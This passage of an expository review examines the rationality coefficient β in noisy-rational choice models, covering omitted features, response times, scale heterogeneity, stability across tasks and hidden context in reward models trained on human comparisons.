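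McFadden credits the problem to the economist Gérard Debreu, who pointed out in 1960 that the rule gives two similar options too high a combined probability. McFadden illustrates it with a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Later writers usually use a train, a red bus and a blue bus, as Rodríguez does in his lecture notes. Debreu's example is an objection to the principle of independence, which Luce had taken as his axiom and which the noisy-rational model satisfies. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* incorrectly states that Debreu introduced the principle and that the model violates it.

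Adding the weather to the model partly corrects the prediction. If the learner applies the rule separately to dry and wet mornings, it predicts that the second bus will reduce the train's share from 95% to 90% on dry mornings and from 45% to 29% on wet ones. The average is about 60%, which is closer to 70% than the original 54% was. The remaining gap comes from treating everything else the learner doesn't know as independent for the two buses, when most of it probably affects both.

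Changing the shape of the errors wouldn't solve the problem. McFadden argues that any formula based only on the options' average utilities will have similar trouble, because it ignores how alike the options are. Athey and Imbens, in *Discrete Choice Models with Multiple Unobserved Choice Characteristics*, describe nested models, which group similar options together and apply the independence assumption only within each group. With both buses in one group, such a model can predict 70%, 15% and 15%. Wise and Hausman (1978) instead let the errors of different options be correlated and let tastes vary from person to person. McFadden had considered such models impractical for more than four options, but Wise and Hausman found a feasible way to estimate them. In both approaches, the modeller needs more than one number to describe what the model leaves out.

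### When ignorance justifies the formula

The omitted-feature reading therefore gives a modeller a reason to treat choices as random, but not necessarily to use this formula. According to McFadden, if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the formula holds only if that distribution is Gumbel. A learner's ignorance alone is unlikely to produce errors that meet these conditions. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of evidence from choice studies, concludes that the random part of utility is probably related to the part modellers observe, and that its variance probably differs between people, places and times.

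The conditions matter when the learner uses a fitted value of β × gap to predict what the commuter would do with another option or a different fare. Describing how often she chooses the train over one bus hardly depends on them, because some value of β × gap will fit any proportion.

A modeller who doesn't know the shape of the errors can also do without the formula. McFadden describes a method by Charles Manski that finds the preferences that correctly predict the most choices, whatever distribution the errors follow. If the model leaves out the weather, its best prediction is that the commuter always takes the train, which is right on 70% of mornings. If the model includes the weather, its best prediction is the train when it is dry and the bus when it is wet, which is right on 75%. This method recovers the relative importance of features but not their overall scale, so it doesn't estimate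 β.

### Hidden context in preference data

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons face the same problem on a large scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the date or the instructions the rater followed. They also count random errors of judgement as hidden context, much as McFadden treats one fluctuating person and many different people as equivalent. In their analysis, once the hidden context is fixed, a rater always picks the option with the higher utility, or picks either with equal probability if they tie. Apart from ties, all the apparent randomness therefore comes from information the model doesn't receive.

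They then prove that a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other options. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility because a comparison doesn't record how much the two options differ in utility.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that information about the grants lowers utility by one unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor a reply without it. With β set to 1, the reward model would score a reply with the information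 1.39 lower than one without it, and the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

The reward model can get the ranking wrong even when the majority answer for every pair is correct. Suppose the app asks the commuter each morning to compare two options chosen at random from three.

| Share of mornings | Train | Bus | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 49% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The numbers are her utilities. The train has the highest average, about 1.5 against 1 for the bus, and it beats both the bus and walking on 51% of mornings. But the bus always beats walking and beats the train 49% of the time, so the bus wins more comparisons and gets the highest score. If the app never asked about walking, the train would come first. As with the second bus, the comparison between two options depends on a third that shouldn't affect it.

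Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a condition under which the reward model correctly ranks options by their average utility. Besides this average, each option's utility has a part that varies with the hidden context. The ranking is correct if these varying parts are independent across options, follow the same distribution and satisfy a mild technical condition. The condition doesn't hold for the weather if there are two buses. It also doesn't hold for income in the college example, because income affects the usefulness of some replies much more than that of others. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the correct ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A learner that observed utilities directly could recover the averages, which supports Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask raters how much they would pay for an improvement.

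Hidden differences in taste also cast doubt on attempts to measure raters' skill. If the online workers in Shejole and colleagues' data differ in what they value, a careful worker with unusual tastes will get a low β because she often disagrees with the others.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested the models on a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models weren't told which question a rater had answered. In one version, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it was trained only on the harm comparisons, and 53% when it was trained on both. A second version gave lower figures (63%,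 53% and 41%) but the same pattern. Mixing two objectives therefore made people's judgements look noisier, as the omitted-feature reading predicts. Because the two versions gave such different figures, the share of variation that replies didn't account for in the helpfulness comparisons (11% or 37%) is not a reliable measure of raters' noise.

The mixture also affected which replies the models scored higher. In one test, the models scored a safe and a harmful reply to each of a set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 52% of the prompts when trained only on helpfulness, 4% when trained only on harm and 25% when trained on both. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range reduced the last figure to 13% in the better of the two new versions, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

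### Whether a catch-all can be wrong

This reading can explain any behaviour if the only evidence is how often the commuter chose each of two options. If she takes the bus for no apparent reason, a defender of the reading can always suppose that she had a reason the learner didn't record. With more evidence, the reading rules out some behaviour.

With three options, there are patterns of choice that no hidden feature can explain. Suppose that when only two options are available, the commuter chooses the train over the bus on 80% of mornings, the bus over the bicycle on 80%, and the bicycle over the train on 80%. If she is consistent, she has some ranking of the three each morning. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 240%. McFadden gives a general test of this kind. It assumes that the hidden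 features don't depend on which options are available, and the critic would be right if they did.

The learner can also check whether a particular feature is missing. McFadden suggests comparing the number of times people chose each option with the number the model predicted. Over 100 dry and 100 wet mornings, the model without weather predicts 70 train journeys in each group, but the commuter makes 95 on dry mornings and 45 on wet ones. Chi-squared, the standard measure of misfit, is about 60, when chance alone would push it above 3.8 only 5% of the time. But this check works only for features that the learner has recorded and the model doesn't already use.

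The defender's best reply is that this reading can be tested. If a missing feature is causing the apparent noise and is unrelated to the others, adding it should raise β, provided the learner keeps the unit of utility fixed, for example in pounds. Suppose the commuter's true β is 1 per pound and the train fare falls by £1. The share of mornings she takes the train rises overall from 70% to about 84%, so a learner that ignores the weather would estimate β at only 0.78 per pound. Once it includes the weather, its estimate should rise to 1. The learner should confirm the improvement on new mornings, because even an irrelevant feature usually improves the fit to old data.

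Someone who holds the noise reading would expect the same rise, since the weather can affect people's choices even if their thinking is noisy. As the learner adds omitted features, β should keep rising without limit if those features are the whole explanation, but level off if people's thinking is also noisy.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment in which a model could include almost everything relevant to the choice. One participant looked at pairs of coloured boxes and clicked the redder one. The experimenters set the amount of red exactly and showed each of 61 differences in redness 100 times. The participant still made mistakes on 9% of trials, and made fewer of them as the difference grew. The experiment tested only one person on a perceptual task, but like the reversals on repeated gambles, it suggests that some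 noise would remain even if the model left nothing relevant out. A lapse of attention doesn't make the other box redder, just as misreading the departure board doesn't make the bus better for the commuter, so the defender would have trouble counting attention as the missing feature.

The follow-up experiment also shows a weakness in the defender's prediction. The participant chose one of the two positions on the screen about 60% of the time, although the redder box appeared equally often in each. The paper suggests that the participant may have had a dominant left eye or found it slightly easier to move the mouse to one side. Adding position to the model would improve its predictions and could raise β, even though position had nothing to do with which box was redder. Similarly, if adding the weather raises the commuter's β, the learner can conclude that rain affects her choices. The learner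 would still have to find out whether she takes the bus to stay dry or because rain makes her misjudge how long the bus will take.

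## Can choices distinguish a noisy chooser from a weak preference?

Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish a noisy chooser from a weak preference, because they determine only the product of β and the utility gap, which is about 0.85 for the commuter. To separate the two factors, the learner needs something else, such as a task with known rewards, a unit of measure like money, the time the commuter takes to decide, or her own account of how strongly she feels. Each of these requires an assumption that the learner can't confirm from her record of train and bus rides.

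### Calibration tasks and common yardsticks

Suppose an experimenter calibrates the commuter's β by showing her pairs of routes on a map and paying her £1 more for picking the faster one. If she picks it 88% of the time, her log-odds are 2, so her β is 2 per pound. Dividing 0.85 by 2 puts the train's advantage over the bus at about 42p. But this assumes her β is the same on the way to work as in the experiment. If it is only 0.5 on the way to work, the train's advantage is £1.70. The calculation also assumes she cares only about the £1. If she also enjoys getting the answer right, the gap in the experiment was worth more than £1 to her, and her β is less than 2 per pound.

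Real fares can provide a standard of comparison without an experiment. Suppose the commuter and a colleague both take the train on 70% of mornings, and then the train fare rises by £1.

| | Commuter | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Train mornings before the rise | 70% | 70% |
| Train mornings after the rise | 59% | 1.6% |
| β per pound | 0.5 | 5 |
| Train's advantage before the rise | £1.70 | £0.17 |
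| Standard deviation of the noise | £3.62 | £0.36 |

When utility is measured in pounds, the commuter has a stronger preference and more noise than her colleague, who is careful but nearly indifferent. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, also express utility in money, so the noise is larger for people who respond less to price.

This comparison assumes that a pound is worth the same to both people. If the commuter is so much richer that a pound matters only a tenth as much to her, the two have the same β and the same utility gap, and differ only in how much they value money. The same problem arises with any other unit, such as ten minutes of sleep, because if people value the unit differently, the learner will attribute that difference to β.

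### What response times reveal

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite extensive laboratory evidence for this and some field evidence. For example, journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use this regularity to infer which option a person prefers on average, a more basic problem than separating β from the gap. Choice frequencies alone don't reveal this if the noise can have any shape. Suppose the train seems better to the commuter by about 1 unit on 70 of 100 mornings, and the bus by about 4 units on the other 30. She usually takes the train, but on average the bus seems better by about 0.5 units. The noisy-rational model rules out such cases by assuming that the noise in the difference between two options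 is symmetric.

Their theorem doesn't need that assumption. It allows noise of any shape, as long as it averages to zero and its distribution has no gaps. It does assume that the time the commuter takes depends only on how large the difference between the options seems to her at that moment, and that larger differences make her faster. The theorem then sets a condition on her choices and times:

P(train, chosen within time t) ≥ P(bus, chosen within time t), for every t

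If this holds, the train's average utility is at least as high as the bus's, and it is strictly higher if the inequality is strict for some t.

To see why, let D be the train's perceived advantage on a given morning, which is negative when the bus seems better. The choices she makes within time t are the ones where D is larger than some size v in either direction, and a shorter time limit corresponds to a larger v. The condition therefore means that D is above v at least as often as it is below −v, for every v. The average of D is

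E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv

and this can't be negative if the expression in brackets never is. In the example where the bus is better on average, the commuter would choose the bus quickly and the train slowly. The condition would fail at short time limits, and the theorem would not say which option she prefers.

The theorem gives only the direction of the commuter's preference. To learn about its size, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric. If D is below zero on 30 mornings in 100, symmetry implies that it is above twice its average on another 30. These are the 30 mornings, out of the 70 train mornings, on which she chose fastest. So if the learner ranks the train mornings from fastest choice to slowest, the 30th shows how long she takes to choose when the perceived advantage is twice the true gap.

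Suppose she also chooses between a tram and the bus on 100 other mornings and takes the tram on 70 of them. A learner that assumed a single β would conclude that the train and the tram are equally good. But suppose her 30th-fastest train choice took two seconds and her 30th-fastest tram choice took five. The train must then be further ahead of the bus than the tram is. Her judgement must also fluctuate more when she compares the train with the bus, or she would have taken the train more often than the tram. In this case, response times distinguish a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weaker one with less noise.

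Response times still don't give the size of either gap. If her utilities and noise doubled, and she took as long over a difference of 2 as she now takes over a difference of 1, her choices and response times would stay the same. Benkert and colleagues show that an analyst who knew exactly how response time depends on the perceived difference could recover the whole distribution of perceived differences, including its average and spread. An analyst who knows only that larger differences make people faster can infer much less. To compare the commuter with her colleague, the analyst would also have to assume that both take equally long over equal differences. Otherwise, a colleague who does everything quickly would seem to have strong preferences.

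A further difficulty is that when a person's tastes vary, which option has the higher average utility can depend on how utility is scaled. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between a 5% chance of winning 20 and a sure payment of 1, and her attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05 if the utility of the sure payment is set to 1 on every occasion. Setting the utility of winning 20 to 1 instead gives the sure payment the higher average utility, by about the same amount. Her response times could show which option she prefers on average only if they depended consistently on the utility difference on one of these scales.

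### Response times in preference learning

Some recent work uses response times to learn rewards from comparisons. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times help most when preferences are strong. This makes sense because if someone takes the train on all 100 mornings, her choices reveal little about how much she prefers it, but how quickly she chooses might reveal more. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the idea to more complex reward functions and uses a method that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

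*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about response times. Its method can rank each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest, and it trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices. It uses only the order of each person's times, so differences in reading speed between people don't matter. In simulations, the method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% as much data, but the simulated times depended on the reward gap, as the method assumes. The test with language models measured preference strength by agreement between raters instead of time. Neither test therefore shows how closely real response times follow the strength of a preference.

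Chatbot replies may be a hard case for this approach. A rater can notice a spelling error in a second but may need a minute to recognize dangerous medical advice. A learner that treated faster choices as stronger preferences would give more weight to the spelling error. Ranking her comparisons separately from other people's would not help, because both times come from the same person.

### Ratings of strength and confidence

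The learner could also ask the commuter how strong her preferences are. Suppose she rates her preference for the train over the bus at 8 out of 10 and her preference for the tram over the bus at 2, but chooses the train over the bus as often as she chooses the tram over the bus. If a rating of 8 means a gap four times as large as a rating of 2, her β must be four times as high when she compares the tram with the bus. If only the order of her ratings is meaningful, the learner can conclude only that β is higher in the tram comparison.

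To compare her ratings with her colleague's, the learner has to assume that both use the scale in the same way. Someone who avoids extreme answers would seem to have weaker preferences than she has, so the learner would infer too high a β from her choices. Asking people how much they would pay gives the scale a clearer unit, but it still requires the earlier assumption about the value of a pound.

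Confidence ratings are less useful for distinguishing a noisy chooser from a weak preference, because a person's confidence, like her choices, may reflect only the product of β and the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues add that collecting explicit ratings of strength takes extra work and that people may have trouble judging their own mental states.

### The dispute over variation in scale and taste

Researchers who study consumer choice have long disagreed about a version of this problem. They typically ask people to choose between products that differ in several features, then estimate a coefficient for each feature, and these coefficients vary a lot from person to person. In a series of papers, Jordan Louviere and colleagues argue that much of this variation comes from differences in β, which they call scale. On this view, many people have similar tastes, but some choose more randomly than others.

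*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane, Louviere and colleagues, 2007) compares models on ten sets of survey data. The standard model, mixed logit, lets each coefficient vary between people, usually following a normal distribution. The new model adds a random multiplier that raises or lowers a person's coefficients together. Models with such a multiplier did better than mixed logit on all ten datasets, according to two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters. Variation in the multiplier seemed to matter more in surveys about medical decisions and mobile phones than in those about pizza delivery, holidays or charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because medical and phone choices are more complex.

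A multiplier on β has the same effect on choices as a multiplier on all of a person's tastes, so Hess and Rose argue that a better fit from adding one isn't evidence that β varies. They tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in time and cost. When they assumed the taste coefficients were normally distributed, adding a multiplier improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 307 points. But the multiplier also changed the shape of the coefficients' distribution, which could have caused the improvement.

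To check, Hess and Rose used lognormal distributions for both the coefficients and the multiplier. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the multiplier could no longer change the distribution's shape. When the model already allowed correlated coefficients, adding the multiplier improved the fit by less than 3 points, a gain they attribute to simulation error. This suggests that the multiplier had helped earlier mainly because the normal distribution fit the data poorly.

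In the models Hess and Train discuss, each coefficient is the product of a person's β and her taste for a feature. Suppose researchers use a survey to estimate these coefficients for two travellers, Anna and Beth.

| | β | Utility of saving 10 minutes | Utility of saving £1 | Estimated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| Beth, if she chooses more consistently | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 and 0.6 |
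| Beth, if she cares more about both | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.6 |

If one route is ten minutes faster than another but costs £1 more, Anna takes the faster route 57% of the time and Beth 65%. Beth's probabilities are the same under either explanation, both for this pair of routes and for any other pair that differs in time and cost.

In a large group of people like Anna and Beth, the coefficients for time and money would be perfectly correlated. Variation in β produces this pattern, but variation in tastes can too. Hess and Train give the example of anglers, among whom those who care most about the number of fish at a site also tend to care most about how attractive it is. A mixed logit model that allows all the coefficients to be correlated can represent both kinds of variation. But if the estimated correlation is 0.3, we can't tell from the model how much of it comes from each. The usual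 version of Fiebig and colleagues' model has only one parameter for correlation, so its estimate combines every source.

The same limitation applies to latent class models, which divide people into groups with different coefficients. Hess and Train do allow for a weaker test, in which a researcher checks whether the correlations have the pattern that variation in β alone would produce. If they don't, tastes must vary in some other way too. A match doesn't show that β is the source, because tastes may be correlated in the same way or the data may be too limited to show a difference.

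Hess and Rose suggest using extra information to explain why β varies. For example, a researcher could measure how engaged each person was with the survey and assume that more engaged people have a higher β. But a traveller may pay close attention to a survey about trains because trains matter more to her, so her engagement would also be related to her tastes. Even if a researcher could isolate variation in β, that variation would not necessarily show that some people think more erratically. Hess and Train define it by how much factors outside the model affect people's choices, so it includes the effects of omitted features.

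### What choices do identify

Anna and Beth both value ten minutes at £2, because 0.6 / 0.3 and 1.2 / 0.6 are both 2. In general, β cancels from the ratio of two coefficients:

(β × taste for time) / (β × taste for money) = taste for time / taste for money

We can therefore infer how someone trades one feature against another without knowing her β. If a third traveller, Carla, has coefficients of 1.2 and 0.3, she values ten minutes at £4. Her relative tastes differ from Anna's whatever their β values are, although we can't tell whether she cares more about time or less about money. The coefficients themselves are harder to compare. Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that reported values depend on arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale.

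Estimating a typical ratio for a group requires more care. In the Danish data, a model with the same coefficients for everyone gave a value of 37.91 kroner for an hour of travel time. A model in which only β varied fit much better, by 1,121 points of log-likelihood, but gave a value of only 8.65 kroner. Attributing all the differences between people to β probably distorted the ratio. Hess and Train also warn against using a normal distribution for the price coefficient, because some people's coefficients would then be close to zero, making their ratios so large that the average is undefined.

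### Which inferences need the split

The app that books the commuter's tickets often doesn't need to separate β from the gap. It can predict how often she will take the train, if nothing changes, from their product alone. It can also work out whether a journey that is ten minutes faster is worth an extra £3 to her, because that depends on the ratio of the weights she gives to time and money, in which β cancels.

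The app can also weigh risks for her. Suppose one connection gets her to work early three times in four but otherwise makes her late. If arriving early raises her log-odds of choosing a journey by 0.5 and arriving late lowers them by 2, the average effect is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, so the app shouldn't book it. Multiplying both effects by the same positive number wouldn't change this conclusion. But the calculation is valid only if β was the same in the choices that produced the two figures. If β was five times as high when she chose between journeys that might make her late, the loss from being late would be only 0.4 on the scale of the first figure. The average effect would then be 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.275, and the app should book the connection.

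Comparing people's utilities does require information about β. Suppose an employer can subsidize either the train or the bus, and the commuter's log-odds favour the train by 0.85 while her colleague's favour the bus by 1.7. The sum of the log-odds favours the bus. But if the commuter's β is 1 and her colleague's is 4, their utility gaps are 0.85 and about 0.43, so the train would bring more total benefit. A reward model trained on many people's comparisons can likewise give more influence to people who choose consistently, even if they have no more at stake.

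Explaining differences between groups also requires separating β from the strength of preferences. Suppose the coefficients for delays and fares are both half as large for older travellers as for younger ones. A planner can use the ratio of the two coefficients to estimate how much older travellers would pay to avoid a delay. But to find out whether older travellers mind delays less than younger ones do, the planner would need to know whether the two groups have the same β.

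## Does the coefficient stay the same across tasks, times and people?

Suppose the commuter's app finds in January that her β is 0.5 per pound when she chooses between the train and the bus. Whether it can use the same figure in June, or when she books a flight, depends on what β measures.

| Reading | What should change β | What should leave β the same |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in thinking | Tiredness, or more steps of reasoning | A new task that takes the same amount of reasoning |
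| Skill | Practice, or an unfamiliar kind of choice | Another task of a familiar kind |
| Effort | Time pressure, difficulty and sometimes stakes | A change that makes thinking neither harder nor more worthwhile |
| Unit of utility | Expressing utility in a different unit | Everything else |
| Omitted features, or the learner's confidence in its model | Adding a feature to the model, or a change in how much the missing ones vary | Practice, if the model and the circumstances stay the same |

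Under the effort reading, how β changes with the stakes depends on the version of the model. In Ortega and Braun's model, doubling the stakes either leaves β unchanged or halves it. In *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games* (Gressani, 2015), players instead choose their own level of rationality by weighing the effort it requires against its benefits.

Higher stakes can raise or lower the commuter's β. Suppose the train is better by one unit of utility and each unit of β takes effort worth 0.21 units. Her best β is then 0.85. If a punctuality bonus doubles the gap, her best β rises to about 1.4. If the gap doubles again, her best β falls to about 1.1, because she would rarely make a mistake anyway and extra care would gain her little.

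### The same people on different tasks

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in one session. In the butterfly game, participants learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, but the right flower brought a reward only 70% of the time. In the box game, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the right box changed without warning. In the button game, they learned which of three buttons to press for each item, and the feedback was always accurate.

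For each game, Eckstein and colleagues fitted the model that best described people's learning and choices. The average temperature (1/β) was 0.095 in the butterfly game and 0.33 in the box game, which correspond to β values of about 10.5 and 3. The model for the button game used a different measure of noise. The fitted values differed more between games than between people playing the same game.

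The unit-of-utility reading could explain the different averages if a reward was worth more in one game than in the other. That difference would multiply everyone's β by the same factor, so the most consistent people in one game would also be the most consistent in the other. People's consistency carried over only partly between games. After allowing for age, noise in the butterfly game predicted noise in the box game (with a coefficient of 0.28) and in the button game (0.19), but noise in the box game hardly predicted noise in the button game (0.04).

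To check whether these relationships were weak only because the estimates were imprecise, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who kept the same parameters in every game, then analysed them in the same way. For two of the three pairs of games, the correlation was significantly lower among real people than among the simulated players. How consistent people were relative to one another therefore seemed to change from game to game.

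Noise fell with age and then levelled off, and this pattern didn't differ significantly between games. This somewhat supports the idea of a general ability that develops in childhood, although the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up. Noisier players also tended to miss more trials and respond more slowly, so attention rather than skill may have carried over between games.

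Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested 548 adults online on five tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. The correlation between the two sessions averaged about 0.64 across all the parameters in their models when they estimated both sessions together. Correlations between tasks were much weaker. Of the groups of similar parameters, only those that play the role of β were related across tasks, and the strongest correlation between two of them was 0.23, or 0.35 when they allowed for imprecise estimates.

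β can also change within one task. In an experiment reported in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people's β was lower when the outcomes of their choices were noisier, but how often the underlying odds changed had no significant effect. This fits awkwardly with Eckstein and colleagues' suggestion that noise was high in the box game because the frequent switches called for more exploration.

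But not every change in a task affects β. *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies* cites earlier work in which healthy volunteers' β didn't vary between blocks of a learning task. The paper therefore also tries a model with one β per person for all six blocks. That model showed the predicted differences between healthy volunteers and people with low mood, while a model with a separate β for each block did not. Letting β vary can therefore change what else a model seems to show about people.

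### Experience in games

The skill reading predicts that β rises with practice, and game theorists also have a reason to expect this. In the model from McKelvey and Palfrey's (1995) *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, each player follows the noisy-rational rule and assumes that the others do too. In equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy-rational response to those of the others. One motivation for the model was that people may need a lot of experience to learn their best response (Compte, 2023). McKelvey and Palfrey expected experience to make players' estimates of their payoffs more precise, which means a higher β in their model.

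A higher β doesn't always make a player more predictable. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails. Anna wins £9 if both choose heads and £1 if both choose tails, while Ben wins £1 if their choices differ. If both have the same β per pound, the equilibrium is as follows.

| β | Anna chooses heads | Ben chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Infinite | 50% | 10% |

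When β is 1, Anna favours heads because of the £9 prize, and Ben doesn't avoid heads often enough to make it a bad choice for her. As β rises, Ben avoids heads more often, and Anna's choices move back towards an even split. An observer who saw only Anna's choices might think that experience had made her more careless. To measure β, the observer has to fit both players' choices together.

Even if β did rise between early and late rounds, the players might only have learned what their options were worth, without their thinking becoming less noisy. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, players' estimates are instead right on average, and only their random errors shrink. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to know what the players believed in the early rounds, and could ask them to predict their opponents' choices.

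Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices in any one game if the errors don't have to follow a particular distribution, such as the Gumbel. To test the theory without fixing the distribution, researchers have to add other assumptions, for example about how the noise changes, if at all, from one game to another.

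### What people see and how they answer

In *Dissecting the random component of utility*, Louviere and colleagues conclude that the variance of random utility is unlikely to be constant even within one person. They recommend treating it as a sum of components, only one of which is hidden differences between people.

β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the random part. Suppose rain accounts for half the variance in the commuter's choices that her app can't explain. In a month without rain, that variance halves and her β rises by about 41%, even though neither her thinking nor the app's model has changed.

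In *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007) tested whether the amount of information people see affects how consistently they choose. They made 32 versions of a survey about pizzas and fruit juices and randomly assigned 18 students to each. Every description gave the brand and price, but the versions differed in which of seven other features they mentioned, such as a pizza's crust or delivery time. Each student said whether they would buy each of 32 products.

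Leaving out any of the seven pizza features made choices significantly more consistent but had no significant effect on how much the students liked the pizzas on average. For juice, leaving out a feature made choices more consistent in all but one case and sometimes affected how willing people were to buy.

This is consistent with the omitted-feature reading, on which β falls when features that affect the chooser are missing from the learner's model. Here, the students didn't see the missing features either. If students disagree about thick crusts, their choices will look erratic under a model with one set of tastes for everyone when the survey includes the crust, but not when it leaves the crust out. The effort reading explains the result just as simply, because shorter descriptions are easier to evaluate. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate variation within people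 from variation between them, so their results don't favour either explanation.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a small study of how β depends on the way people give feedback. Seven people aged 21 to 58 worked with a grid of coloured cells, where a reward function gave each colour a value. For each of five reward functions, they compared five pairs of paths and gave five demonstrations by moving through the grid. The researchers deliberately made the controls slippery so that the demonstrations would be hard.

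For each of five reward functions, one study estimated β from people's feedback on the other four, then used it to infer the reward. This worked better than setting β to 1 when people gave demonstrations. It made less difference for comparisons, because people's answers were close to optimal. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

The same people, pursuing the same rewards, were therefore nearly optimal at one task and well short of optimal at the other. This is hard to reconcile with a single β for each person. It fits the skill and effort readings if people found the controls difficult to master, but some of their errors may have come from poor motor control rather than poor decisions, since a person who knows which way to go can still slide past the turn.

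The study can't show how much β depends on difficulty in general, because it used only one difficult interface. Demonstrations also differ from comparisons in the number of options and in how the choice rule applies. Seven people are too few to estimate how much β varies in the population, and the study can't show whether a person's β would be the same a month later.

Estimates for each person would also be imprecise, because the four other reward functions provide only 20 comparisons per person. If someone picked the better path in 18 of 20 comparisons with a gap of one unit, her estimated β would be 2.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.7.

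### A different coefficient for each place

Since β seems to depend on the situation, a modeller could build that dependence into the choice rule. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the question. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* lets it vary with the state, meaning the situation a person is in at each step of a task. A state might be a place on the commuter's journey, such as a familiar station or an icy flight of steps. If the rewards are all penalties, the probability of a journey is proportional to

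exp(−Σ β(s) × penalty(s))

where the sum runs over the states she passes through.

The learner can't separate one person's penalties from their β function, just as it can't separate β from the utility gap. The paper therefore assumes that several people share the same penalties but have different β functions.

Even when people share penalties, the learner can double the platform's penalty and halve everyone's β there without changing its predictions. It can infer that the commuter's β on the platform is three times her neighbour's, but not what either value is. The paper also requires β and the penalties to be weighted sums of features of the state. This rules out many such changes, but the learner can still double all the penalties and halve every β.

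The formula can also predict that a person will choose a worse route because she is less reliable on it. Suppose the commuter can take the icy steps, with a penalty of 4, or a dry detour, with a penalty of 1. Because she is clumsy on ice, her β is 0.1 on the steps and 1 on the detour. The steps then contribute −0.4 to the exponent and the detour −1, so the model predicts that she takes the steps about 65% of the time. Her clumsiness should make her movements on the ice less reliable, but the formula treats a low β as a weak preference, so it makes her less averse to going there. Applying β(s) to the decision she makes in each state, rather than to the penalty for being there, would avoid this.

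Little evidence supports the proposal so far. In a simple simulation, the method seemed to recover the parameters of agents that followed the model exactly. The paper also outlines tests using recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, but its author did not run them.

### When β describes the person

If β can take a different value for every task, interface and place, it may no longer describe the person. But a trait can vary with circumstances and still belong to someone. A runner is slower uphill, yet we can say that she is faster than her brother if she usually beats him on any course. The equivalent claim about β would be

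β = the person's factor × the task's factor

Suppose the commuter's β is 4 when she compares routes on a map and 1 when she travels to work, while her neighbour's values are 2 and 0.5. Each person's β changes between the tasks, but the commuter's is twice her neighbour's in both, so the relative difference between them is stable. If her neighbour's β were 2 for the journey to work, their results on the map would not predict who chooses more consistently when travelling.

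The evidence supports only a weak version of this claim. The highest correlation that Pike and colleagues found between people's β on two tasks was 0.35, which means that β on one task explains about 12% of the variation in β on the other. If an app estimated the commuter's β from a map task, the estimate would be a weak guide to how consistently she chooses on the way to work, and not accurate enough to reuse there.

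Comparisons of β are most informative when only one thing changes. If the commuter repeats the same task for the same prizes, a higher β in the later session shows that her choices have become more sensitive to the prizes, but not why. If she and her neighbour do the task for the same prizes, the one with the higher β responds more consistently to a given difference in money, provided they care equally about money. Comparing her β per pound with and without the weather in the app's model also changes only one thing.

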